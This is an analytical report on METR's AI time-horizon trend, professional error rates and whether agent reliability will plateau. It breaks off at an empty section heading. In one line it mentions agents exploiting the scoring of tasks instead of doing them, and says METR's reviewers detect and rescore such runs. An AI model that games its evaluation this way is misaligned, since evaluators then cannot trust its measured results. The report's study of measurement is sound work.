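# Will AI Capability on Professional Tasks Level Off or Reach Professional Reliability?

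## The question and how capability trends are plotted

A capability trend plots a measure of what the best AI systems can do against their release dates. The best-known one comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI agents. An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a command line, and runs in a loop to carry out a task in many steps. METR estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of the best agents rose from a couple of seconds in 2019 to about a working week by late 2026.

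The chart alone is not enough to tell whether this growth will level off before agents do professional work as dependably as a competent human. For example, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% success. For 80% success, the estimate on METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is only about an hour. Stronger models have come out since, but the 80% figure is always much shorter than the 50% figure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

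Even the 80% figure falls well short of answering the question, because few people would keep a bookkeeper who got one set of accounts in five wrong. Both figures are also averages over a collection of tasks, so they hide differences between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could accept that if someone knew beforehand which group a new task belonged to, but a time horizon can't be used to tell. It also doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and says it is stuck from one that confidently hands over broken work, because METR counts both as failures.

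The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours.

### Scores with a ceiling and scores without one

Most AI tests report the share of questions that a model gets right, so no score can pass 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%. Models kept improving after 2023, but a plot of these scores alone would suggest that progress had nearly stopped, because the test no longer had questions hard enough to show the improvement. Over roughly the same years, by the figures Lee gives, METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 3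 hours for GPT-5. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems all score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

METR's scale has no fixed maximum, because a task can always be longer, but in practice the longest tasks in the collection set a limit. In early 2026, those tasks took people about 30 hours. When a model starts solving the hardest tasks, the collection can no longer set an upper bound on its ability, and the confidence interval becomes very wide. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like 8 hours or 20. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection. A test with a maximum score can therefore make steady progress look like a plateau, while a leap on an open-ended test can be mostly noise if the test has too few hard tasks.

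Unlike degrees on a thermometer, the steps on either sort of scale do not represent equal amounts of what is being measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks might be a bigger or smaller advance than going from ten hours to twenty. The claim that AI is improving exponentially on METR's chart is about the length of tasks, and intelligence and usefulness may have grown faster or slower.

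Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is the stretch in which the quantity doubles. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D days, then after d days it is

h₀ × 2^(d/D)

A quantity that doubles every 207 days grows about 3.4-fold a year, and one that doubles every 131 days grows almost 7-fold. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount.

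A logistic curve is S-shaped. Its formula is

K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(d − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, m is the date of the midpoint and e is the constant 2.718. Well before the midpoint the curve is almost exactly exponential. At the midpoint it has reached half of K, and its percentage growth has already dropped to half the initial rate. After that it flattens towards K. This is what makes forecasting from the early stretch so treacherous: the two curves look the same there, and one of them ends.

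### How METR gets from tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, picking out which of four file names is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Another, writing custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

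METR first hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them generally the same instructions as the agents, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The team collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates instead for 21 tasks.

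These experts were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. On problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "12-hour task" therefore takes 12 hours for a capable person who is new to it. The experts also failed often, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The human times come only from successful attempts, so they don't measure how often a professional would succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis, which suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single point on it.

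In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but regard the premise that human time measures difficulty as flawed. But Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in success rates, averaged across models. Human time therefore seems to be a decent guide to what agents find hard, at least among tasks of this kind, though tasks of equal length still differ widely in difficulty.

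Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs). Where a task had a graded score, the researchers turned it into a plain success or failure, with a threshold that represented human performance. They then fitted this formula to each agent's record:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human expert, and h is the agent's time horizon. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms make the step from one hour to two count the same as the step from ten to twenty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers know t and the results of the runs, and they fit h and β to match those results as closely as possible.

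Reading off the horizon is then simple. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is 0.5. For the 80% horizon, one looks for the length at which the same curve crosses 0.8. Take Claude Opus 4.6, with h at 12 hours. A slope of about 0.56, worked out backwards from its two rounded horizons using natural logarithms, reproduces both of them:

| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success |
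|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 32% |

The decline is gentle, which is why the two horizons lie so far apart. A steeper slope would bring them closer together.

This S-curve describes one agent at one date, across tasks of different lengths. It doesn't show whether progress over the years follows a logistic curve, although the two curves share a name and a formula and people confuse them.

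The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. A later version of the paper, which included OpenAI's o3, released that April, gave 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. That line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. A sceptical post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the assumed shape of the fit makes a straight trend almost automatic.

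METR updated the seven-month figure in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and puts the doubling time for models since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. On the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was already 165 days, and the new tasks brought it down to 131. So about half the difference between 196 and 131 comes from looking only at recent models and the other half from changing the test, and the 131-day figure doesn't show that AI progress suddenly sped up by that much. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but human experts had timed only five of those.

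METR again raised the ceiling on measurable task length in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Drawing on The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives a time horizon of about a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

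### Three answers

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The horizons it can measure have grown at nearly the same rate. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. If both trends continue, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 is a delay, and the 80% horizon would reach 12 hours after three to four more doublings. METR does not claim that this would automate whole jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

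Ge, Bastani and Bastani doubt that the trend line will stay straight and hold that growth may level off unless there are new breakthroughs. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular forecast of the ceiling, but a much weaker reason to think there is no ceiling. The November 2026 figures favour METR so far, but they would look the same if growth were going to level off later.

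A third group thinks that success on tests may keep rising while dependable work lags behind. In a Princeton study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent can succeed more often on average and still be erratic. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks in November and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar, and that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the curves continue at those levels. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart reveals almost nothing about the replacement of human workers because the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. That seems too strong, given how regularly success falls with task length. His complaint that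 the tasks are unrealistic is harder to dismiss, and METR concedes much of it.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside the AI companies to estimate that agents reach 80% success on real work only for tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour. He also thinks the gap between such figures and the forecasts is widening. Performance on real work is still improving, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But top test scores don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

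METR could be right about its chart and Naam could also be right about office work. This report starts with the professional standard, because "too soon" has no clear meaning until the standard specifies how often a competent human succeeds, how serious an error may be, and what a professional does when in doubt. The next questions are whether the trend is already bending and whether anything, such as a shortage of money or data, is likely to bend it. Even if the trend continues, it must be measured at the success rate the standard requires. The section after that covers dependability, meaning whether an agent that did a job properly once will do it properly again on another day, with the request worded differently. Later sections compare finished work with a professional's, and test results with what happens in real jobs. Checking and correction come last, because an agent that falls short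 alone may still reach the standard when a person or another system catches its mistakes.

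## Deciding what professional reliability requires

A professional standard only makes sense for one named task. "Accounting" is too broad, since an agent might enter invoices almost perfectly and still be very bad at determining which state's tax applies to a sale. Preparing a small shop's quarterly sales-tax return, for a fee of $200, is narrow enough.

### Writing the standard down

A shop owner and an accountant might agree on something like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

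| Part of the standard | Entry for the sales-tax return |
|---|---|
| Range of cases | Any quarter the shop is likely to have, including ones with refunds, missing invoices or sales in several states |
| Acceptable work | A senior accountant would file the return without changing a figure |
| Success rate | At least 98 returns in 100 |
| Ceiling on serious errors | At most 1 return in 1,000 misstates the tax by more than 10% |
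| When to ask or refer | Ask the owner about missing records; send sales with unclear tax status to a specialist |
| Repair | The preparer corrects a faulty return for free and pays any penalty |

The range of cases a reliability standard should cover is easy to get wrong. If nine in ten of a company's quarters are routine, an accounting agent can succeed 90% of the time while failing every unusual quarter, and companies hire accountants in large part to handle the unusual ones.

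Deciding whether work is acceptable takes a judge who knows that kind of work. When METR tested agents on real problems in its own software, the people who maintained the code graded each solution as they would a colleague's. Kwa and colleagues describe a scale on which a solution scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed small changes before anyone could use it, 0.75 if it was usable with trivial flaws, and 1 if it was ready to use. An employer cares most about the line between 0.25 and 0.75. The maintainers largely agreed in their scoring, with correlations of 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for outside contractors.

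Serious errors need their own limit because a single error rate counts them together with trivial ones. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* shows how to separate them. Consultants reviewed 993 reports that trainee radiologists had written on urgent scans, and disagreed with 14.5%. Most disagreements were minor. Those that would change the patient's treatment affected 5.6% of reports, and major ones affected 1.8%. A hospital could reasonably tolerate the overall disagreement rate and still refuse to let the rate of major disagreements rise at all.

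A low ceiling on serious errors also takes many tests to verify. To be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than 1 return in 1,000, a tester would need to check about 3,000 returns in a row without finding one. After 100 returns without a serious error, the tester could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100.

Some professions already count it as an error to proceed alone when in doubt. The Royal College of Pathologists, whose members diagnose disease from tissue samples, has an error category for failing to seek a second opinion in an obviously difficult case. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments of Wigan and Salford* assigned 3 of the 28 errors it classified to this category. The reliability standard should also limit referrals, because otherwise an agent could pass by referring every case.

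Repairing the damage from errors is the part of professional reliability most likely to be lost when an agent replaces a person. An agent can redo a tax return but can't pay a penalty, so the agreement has to name a person or company that will.

### How often professionals make mistakes

The 98% in the table needs a justification. Requiring 100% would be wrong because no profession achieves it. But measured error rates vary enormously, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted.

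Radiology has unusually good data on errors because the images remain available for others to check. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reports that errors affect about 3–5% of scans in day-to-day practice. By a common definition, an error is an interpretation that differs substantially from what the radiologist's peers would agree on. When researchers re-examine old scans, the average error rate is about 30%.

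Hindsight explains part of that gap. In one study, reviewers re-examined earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Those who knew the outcome saw signs of cancer in 75% of the mammograms, compared with 41% for those who didn't. Brady therefore prefers the word "discrepancy" for many of these cases, since competent radiologists can reasonably disagree about a scan. Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own.

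At the other extreme, *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies* found only 26 cases with discrepancies among 38,824 pathology specimens, or about one in 1,500. The analysis started from 32 suspected discrepancies, six of which turned out not to be discrepancies, so its count can't include errors that nobody suspected. The low rate therefore doesn't show that pathologists are fifty times as careful as radiologists.

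The error rate in spreadsheets depends heavily on whether it is measured per formula or per workbook. For *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) had trained auditors examine 50 workbooks in use at organisations, containing 270,722 formulas in total. The auditors found errors in 1.79% of formulas when they included risky practices, such as typing a number directly into a formula, and in 0.87% when they counted only formulas that gave a wrong result. However, 86% of the workbooks contained at least one wrong result. The true rates are probably higher, because the auditors couldn't consult the people who built the workbooks or check most of the input data.

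If each of 100 cells feeding into one total has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A 99% success rate per cell can therefore mean a 37% success rate per job, so a standard that gives a percentage without a unit, such as per cell or per job, is close to useless.

Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gathers four large collections of code inspections in industry, in which reviewers found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. Panko puts the usual error rate for simple but non-trivial mental work, such as writing or calculating, at 1–5%. Experience helps less than one would expect. Novices make at most about twice as many errors as experienced people, and the rate hardly falls after roughly six months on a job.

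In a March 2026 note on its statistical model, METR mentions a human failure rate of one in 100 to one in 200 on truly trivial tasks. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which distorts the fitted curve, so METR tried a version that multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. Research on human reliability inspired the 0.995 figure, but METR says it did not consider the choice carefully.

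METR's own data don't fit the estimate of one error in 100 to 200 very well. Kwa and colleagues had METR staff do software tasks that take under a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, failing about one in 19, even though METR had already dropped tasks that more than one person failed. GPT-4 succeeded 98% of the time on the same set. The staff were timed, and on many questions they had only one chance to answer. The estimate may be fair for a careful person on a trivial task, but it is a rough guess and of little use for judging error rates on sales-tax returns.

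Nobody should expect professional work to be free of slips. If one step in 200 failed without being corrected, a job of 100 steps would go wrong about 39% of the time. People complete long jobs because they correct some of their slips and because many of the rest don't matter. Organisations were relying on the workbooks that Powell and colleagues audited, even though the workbooks contained wrong formulas. Clients pay for work without errors that matter to them, so the standard has to say which errors those are.

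### Why human baselines mislead

Researchers can measure the human success rate by having people take the same test as the AI. They call the result a human baseline, and the people baseliners. METR's baseliners are skilled, and METR paid them to try hard, but their results don't directly give the professional standard.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners in the same way as for AI models. METR paid the baseliners for up to eight hours a task, so their horizon should have been around eight hours, but it was about 1.5 hours. Taken at face value, this would mean that o3, at 110 minutes, had overtaken human experts by April 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, had a horizon eight times as long as theirs.

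METR has good reason not to believe the 1.5-hour figure. Baseliners received bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving on. Some gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. METR only needed times from successful attempts, but the pay scheme makes the failure rate a poor measure of skill. An accountant, by contrast, can't abandon one client's tax return because another's looks easier. METR attributes only part of the failures to incentives, though. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task, which also happens in ordinary jobs when an employer hires the wrong person.

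The baseliners also lacked the context that an employee has. In METR's trial on its own software, a maintainer took under five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, while a contractor took 93 minutes. The AI models of the time failed this task in all of about 30 attempts. Unfamiliar tools tended to slow the contractors, while the models knew the tools but struggled with how the project fitted together. An agent that outperforms a newcomer may still be much less capable than the employee it would replace, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

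The baseliners' skill biases the times in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much better than the average software engineer, so they may have finished faster than most employees who were equally new to the work. The two biases partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much. Individual times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

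Even the pass mark can reflect a choice that is easy to miss. Seven of METR's original tasks were eight-hour research problems with graded scores, and METR set the threshold for success at the average score of experts who had spent seven to nine hours on them. Unless the scores were skewed, about half of those experts would have failed. That threshold is sensible for testing whether an agent matches a typical expert, but it is a poor test of whether the agent's work is acceptable, because an employer might accept less than the average or need much more.

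Baselines are still useful if the people who publish them explain how they got them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what a developer should disclose: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how they scored, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. If the baseline is used as a professional standard, the developer should also disclose what participants were paid if they gave up and whether they knew the client.

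### When an unchecked agent is worth using

An owner choosing between an agent and an accountant may not need the agent to be as good. It only needs to be good enough for its price. Let c_H be what the accountant charges and c_AI what the agent costs. Let q be the accountant's success rate, p the agent's, and L the cost of a failure. If nobody checks the work, the agent is cheaper overall when

c_AI + (1 − p)L < c_H + (1 − q)L

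Each side is the price of the work plus the expected cost of its failures. Moving the failure costs to one side and the prices to the other gives (q − p)L < c_H − c_AI. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the success rate the agent needs:

p > q − (c_H − c_AI) ÷ L

The agent's success rate can be lower than the accountant's by up to the money it saves per return divided by the cost of a failure. Suppose the accountant charges $200 and succeeds 98% of the time, while the agent costs $5. The agent saves $195 per return. If a failure costs $5,000, then 195 ÷ 5,000 is 3.9%, so the agent must succeed more than 94.1% of the time to be cheaper overall. At exactly 94.1%, both options cost an average of $300 per return, including the cost of failures.

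| Cost of a failure | Average cost with the accountant | Success rate the agent must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $210 | 59.0% |
| $1,000 | $220 | 78.5% |
| $5,000 | $300 | 94.1% |
| $50,000 | $1,200 | 97.6% |
| $500,000 | $10,200 | 97.96% |

An agent that succeeds half the time, the rate behind METR's headline chart, is worth using here only if a failure costs less than about $406. At an 80% success rate, the limit is about $1,083. Those agents are already a bargain for small jobs where failure does little harm. But if an error on a return could cost $50,000, the agent is worth using only if it fails no more than 24 times in 1,000, compared with the accountant's 20, even though it is 40 times cheaper.

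The price gap in the example is plausible. In Kwa and colleagues' tests, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert paid $143.61 an hour would earn for the same task. Even making the agent free would lower the threshold at $5,000 only from 94.1% to 94.0%. The accountant's success rate, q, matters far more, since lowering it by one percentage point lowers the threshold by one point. If accountants actually got only 95% of returns right, the agent would need just 91.1% at $5,000.

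The formula uses the same cost to the owner for a failure by the accountant or the agent, but liability can make those costs differ. If the accountant's insurer covers half of a $5,000 loss, the owner loses only $2,500. The accountant then costs the owner $250 on average, and an agent whose developer covers nothing must succeed 95.1% of the time instead of 94.1%. The law also doesn't treat every failure as blameworthy. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court ruling that a radiologist who misses something is not negligent if they used the skill and care of a reasonable radiologist. It is not obvious what would count as care for an agent, or whose care a court would examine.

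Using a single L also hides differences in how much harm each failure does. Suppose two agents each fail on 5% of returns. Every failure by the first causes $1,000 of damage, so its expected loss is $50 per return. The second has the same success rate, but one return in 1,000 contains a $1 million mistake and its other failures cause $1,000 of damage each, so its expected loss is $1,049. Expected loss still understates the problem for a shop that a $1 million mistake would bankrupt, and it leaves out harm to anyone other than the owner. The formula also doesn't account for many failures happening at once. A thousand shops using the same agent could all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas shops with different accountants would mostly suffer different mistakes.

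Unnoticed errors make measured success rates too high. Panko reports that people checking spreadsheets find about 60% of the errors on average, and that a single person inspecting code finds only 20–40%. If checkers find 60% of an agent's bad returns and count 3% of all its returns as failures, the real failure rate is 5%. The agent's success rate is then 95% rather than 97%, and 95% meets the threshold at $5,000 but not at $50,000. The accountant's 98% may be inflated for the same reason. If an agent's mistakes look more polished than a person's, checkers will miss more of them, and the agent's success rate will be overstated by more.

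The formula also leaves out asking and referring, and here that underrates cautious agents. Suppose an agent gets 79 of 100 returns right, gets 1 wrong and passes 20 to the accountant. Its own success rate is only 79%. But if a failure costs $5,000 and the accountant is still right 98% of the time on the referred returns, the average cost is $115 per return, made up of $5 for the agent, $50 for its failures and $60 for the accountant's share. That is well below the $300 average for the accountant alone, while a bolder agent that gets 90 right and 10 wrong averages $505. The referred returns would probably be harder than average, so $115 is somewhat optimistic, but the cost could rise a lot and still be below $300.

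Checking every solution is another option, but in this example it would cost more than the agent itself. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, which comes to about $8 at $143.61 an hour.

### Average, good and cheap enough

People who say that AI has reached "professional level" may mean that it matches the average professional, that it matches a good one, or that it is cheap enough to use despite its mistakes. In the sales-tax example, the average accountant succeeds 98% of the time, and a good one might succeed 99.5% of the time. If each failure costs $5,000, an unchecked agent is cheap enough at any success rate above 94.1%. An agent that succeeds 96% of the time would therefore be worth using, even though it would fail twice as often as the average accountant.

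Average professional performance is an odd target for an agent. Brady points out that people often mistake the average for the lowest acceptable standard, when about half of all radiologists must fall below the median and most of those are competent. So an agent can be worse than average and still acceptable. An agent that matches the average can also disappoint some firms. Powell and colleagues found that roughly half the workbooks had error rates below the average, while in the worst one 17% of formulas gave wrong results. A firm whose spreadsheets are in the better half would lose accuracy by switching to an average agent.

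The same goes for specialists. In a study that Brady cites, neuroradiologists reread brain and nerve scans that general radiologists had already reported, and found major discrepancies in 13% of them. A hospital might therefore gain from an agent that matches a general radiologist if it has no neuroradiologist, but might not if it has one.

Of these targets, only being cheap enough depends on price and on the damage a failure does, so the same agent can meet it in one office and miss it in another. It is often the easiest to reach. On the $5,000 return, an agent that is cheap enough with 59 failures in 1,000 would have to cut them to 5 to be good.

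## Testing whether the trend is bending

A capability trend can flatten because models have stopped improving or because the test no longer measures their improvement. Researchers should check the test first, since a plateau caused by the test isn't evidence about AI progress. They can then compare how well different curves fit the data. But a curve that fits the results of old models well must also predict those of new ones, and the curves that researchers proposed in early 2026 have now been tested this way.

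### Plateaus that come from the test

A saturated test can't distinguish a good model from an extremely good one. Epoch AI points out that the same happens at the bottom of the scale, where bad and extremely bad models both score 0%. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the middle, so a single test of this kind can't show whether progress over many years is speeding up or slowing down.

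Wrong answer keys make the problem worse. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a gain of less than four points. If both models were marked wrong on all of the roughly 6.5% of questions that contain errors, GPT-4 answered 92.4% of the sound questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 96.5%. On that assumption, the error rate on sound questions fell by more than half, from 7.6% to 3.5%, even though the chart looks almost flat over that period. Halving it again would raise the score by less than two points.

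METR's time horizon has no maximum, but things other than ability can still lower it. A broken task that no agent can pass counts as a failure even for agents able to do the work. An agent can also fail because it runs out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so METR checks that each model had a large enough token budget. Exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task can raise the time horizon, so METR's reviewers look for runs where an agent did this and rescore them.

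Missing measurements can also look like a plateau. METR warns readers not to treat its measurements as a complete list of the most capable models. In mid-2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A line that tracks the best result so far stays flat through such a gap, even if the unmeasured models are more capable.

The most serious problem is a shortage of hard tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at about 16 hours, and posted its warning about measurements above that length.

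*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's collection. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so only five were left to show where its ability ended. If an agent solved every task, METR's formula would fit about equally well with a horizon of 100 hours or 10,000 hours.

Marcus thinks the talk of Mythos Preview "breaking" the chart is overdone, because the tasks have run out only at 50% success and leave plenty of room to measure at 80% or 95%. This is a fair point. Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success, well within the range that METR can measure, so the 80% trend could reveal a slowdown after the 50% trend has become useless. However, 80% estimates depend more on the assumed shape of the success curve than 50% estimates do.

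Marcus also notes that Mythos Preview is close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. When a model jumps on one chart but not on another, a good first guess is that the jump comes from noise or a quirk of the test.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

Even a test with many hard tasks can make a trend appear to bend if its scale is uneven. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models from their results on 228 tasks.

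They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It works out the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their fuller model, the chance of success is

p = σ(α − βθ)

where α is the AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a constant that all the models share. A flexible curve then converts human time into average difficulty. It can take almost any shape as long as longer tasks are not easier on average, and individual tasks can still be easier or harder than their length suggests.

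The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is, on average, hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, the curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

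Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on tasks that were not used to fit it, because a more flexible curve always fits its own data at least as well as a simpler one. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. Both versions of their model were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AI models.

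The study also shows why extra attempts can't make up for a shortage of long tasks. If an agent's repeated runs at a task were independent, about 60% of agent-task pairs would have the same result on every run. The actual figure is 83%, so a sixth attempt at a task that an agent has already failed five times adds very little information.

Because of the flat stretch, an agent whose ability grew steadily would move quickly from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one and then seem to slow down. That range covers almost four doublings, which would take a little over two years at seven months each. METR's published horizons mostly hide this effect. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores, α, to fit METR's axis, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore in practice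 show ability at its tasks, labeled in hours. This is a reason to trust the straightness of the trend more and the hour values less.

There was no data on how difficulty relates to human time for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or quickly with time beyond that point, and that the usual checks on a straight-line model would not detect this. An analyst can guard against being misled by plotting ability alongside the time horizon. If the horizon bends while ability keeps rising steadily, difficulty probably relates to time differently in the new tasks.

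### A curve that had already turned

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the best-known case for a plateau in METR's own data. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which monthly gains shrink, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

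Their logistic curve also fitted the data much better than METR's exponential by the measure they used, mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between curve and data). The error was 27.37 for the logistic curve and 339.93 for the exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

METR had tried a logistic curve too, and by Ge and colleagues' account its inflection lay far in the future. The newer models in the data may explain some of the difference, but the way each team counted errors probably explains a good deal. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizon itself. Two invented misses show how much that changes:

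| | GPT-2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 2 seconds | 137 minutes |
| Value on an imaginary curve | 1 minute | 110 minutes |
| Size of the miss | 30 times too high | 20% too low |
| Squared error in minutes | 0.9 | 729 |
| Squared error in natural logarithms | 11.6 | 0.05 |

When errors are measured in minutes, a 30-fold error on GPT-2 adds almost nothing to the total error, while a modest error on GPT-5 adds hundreds of times as much. The fitting procedure therefore bends the curve to follow the last few models, and the early years have little effect on it. Measuring errors in logarithms gives the same percentage error equal weight for every model.

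Exponential growth means constant percentage growth, so the logarithm of the horizon is a better scale than minutes for deciding whether growth has been exponential. Minutes would be sensible if the only goal were to predict the next model's horizon to within half an hour. It is also unfair to fit METR's line to logarithms and then score it in minutes against a curve fitted to minutes. Ge and colleagues concede this in their limitations, and also that they judged every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

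Another of their results shows that the error figures reveal little about the trend's shape. They also tried a more elaborate exponential model that has METR's simple exponential as a limiting case, so it should fit at least as well. Its mean squared error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's line. This is probably because they fitted the model to the agents' successes and failures instead of to the horizons, so the fitting did not minimise the error they used to score it.

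### Two waves multiplied together

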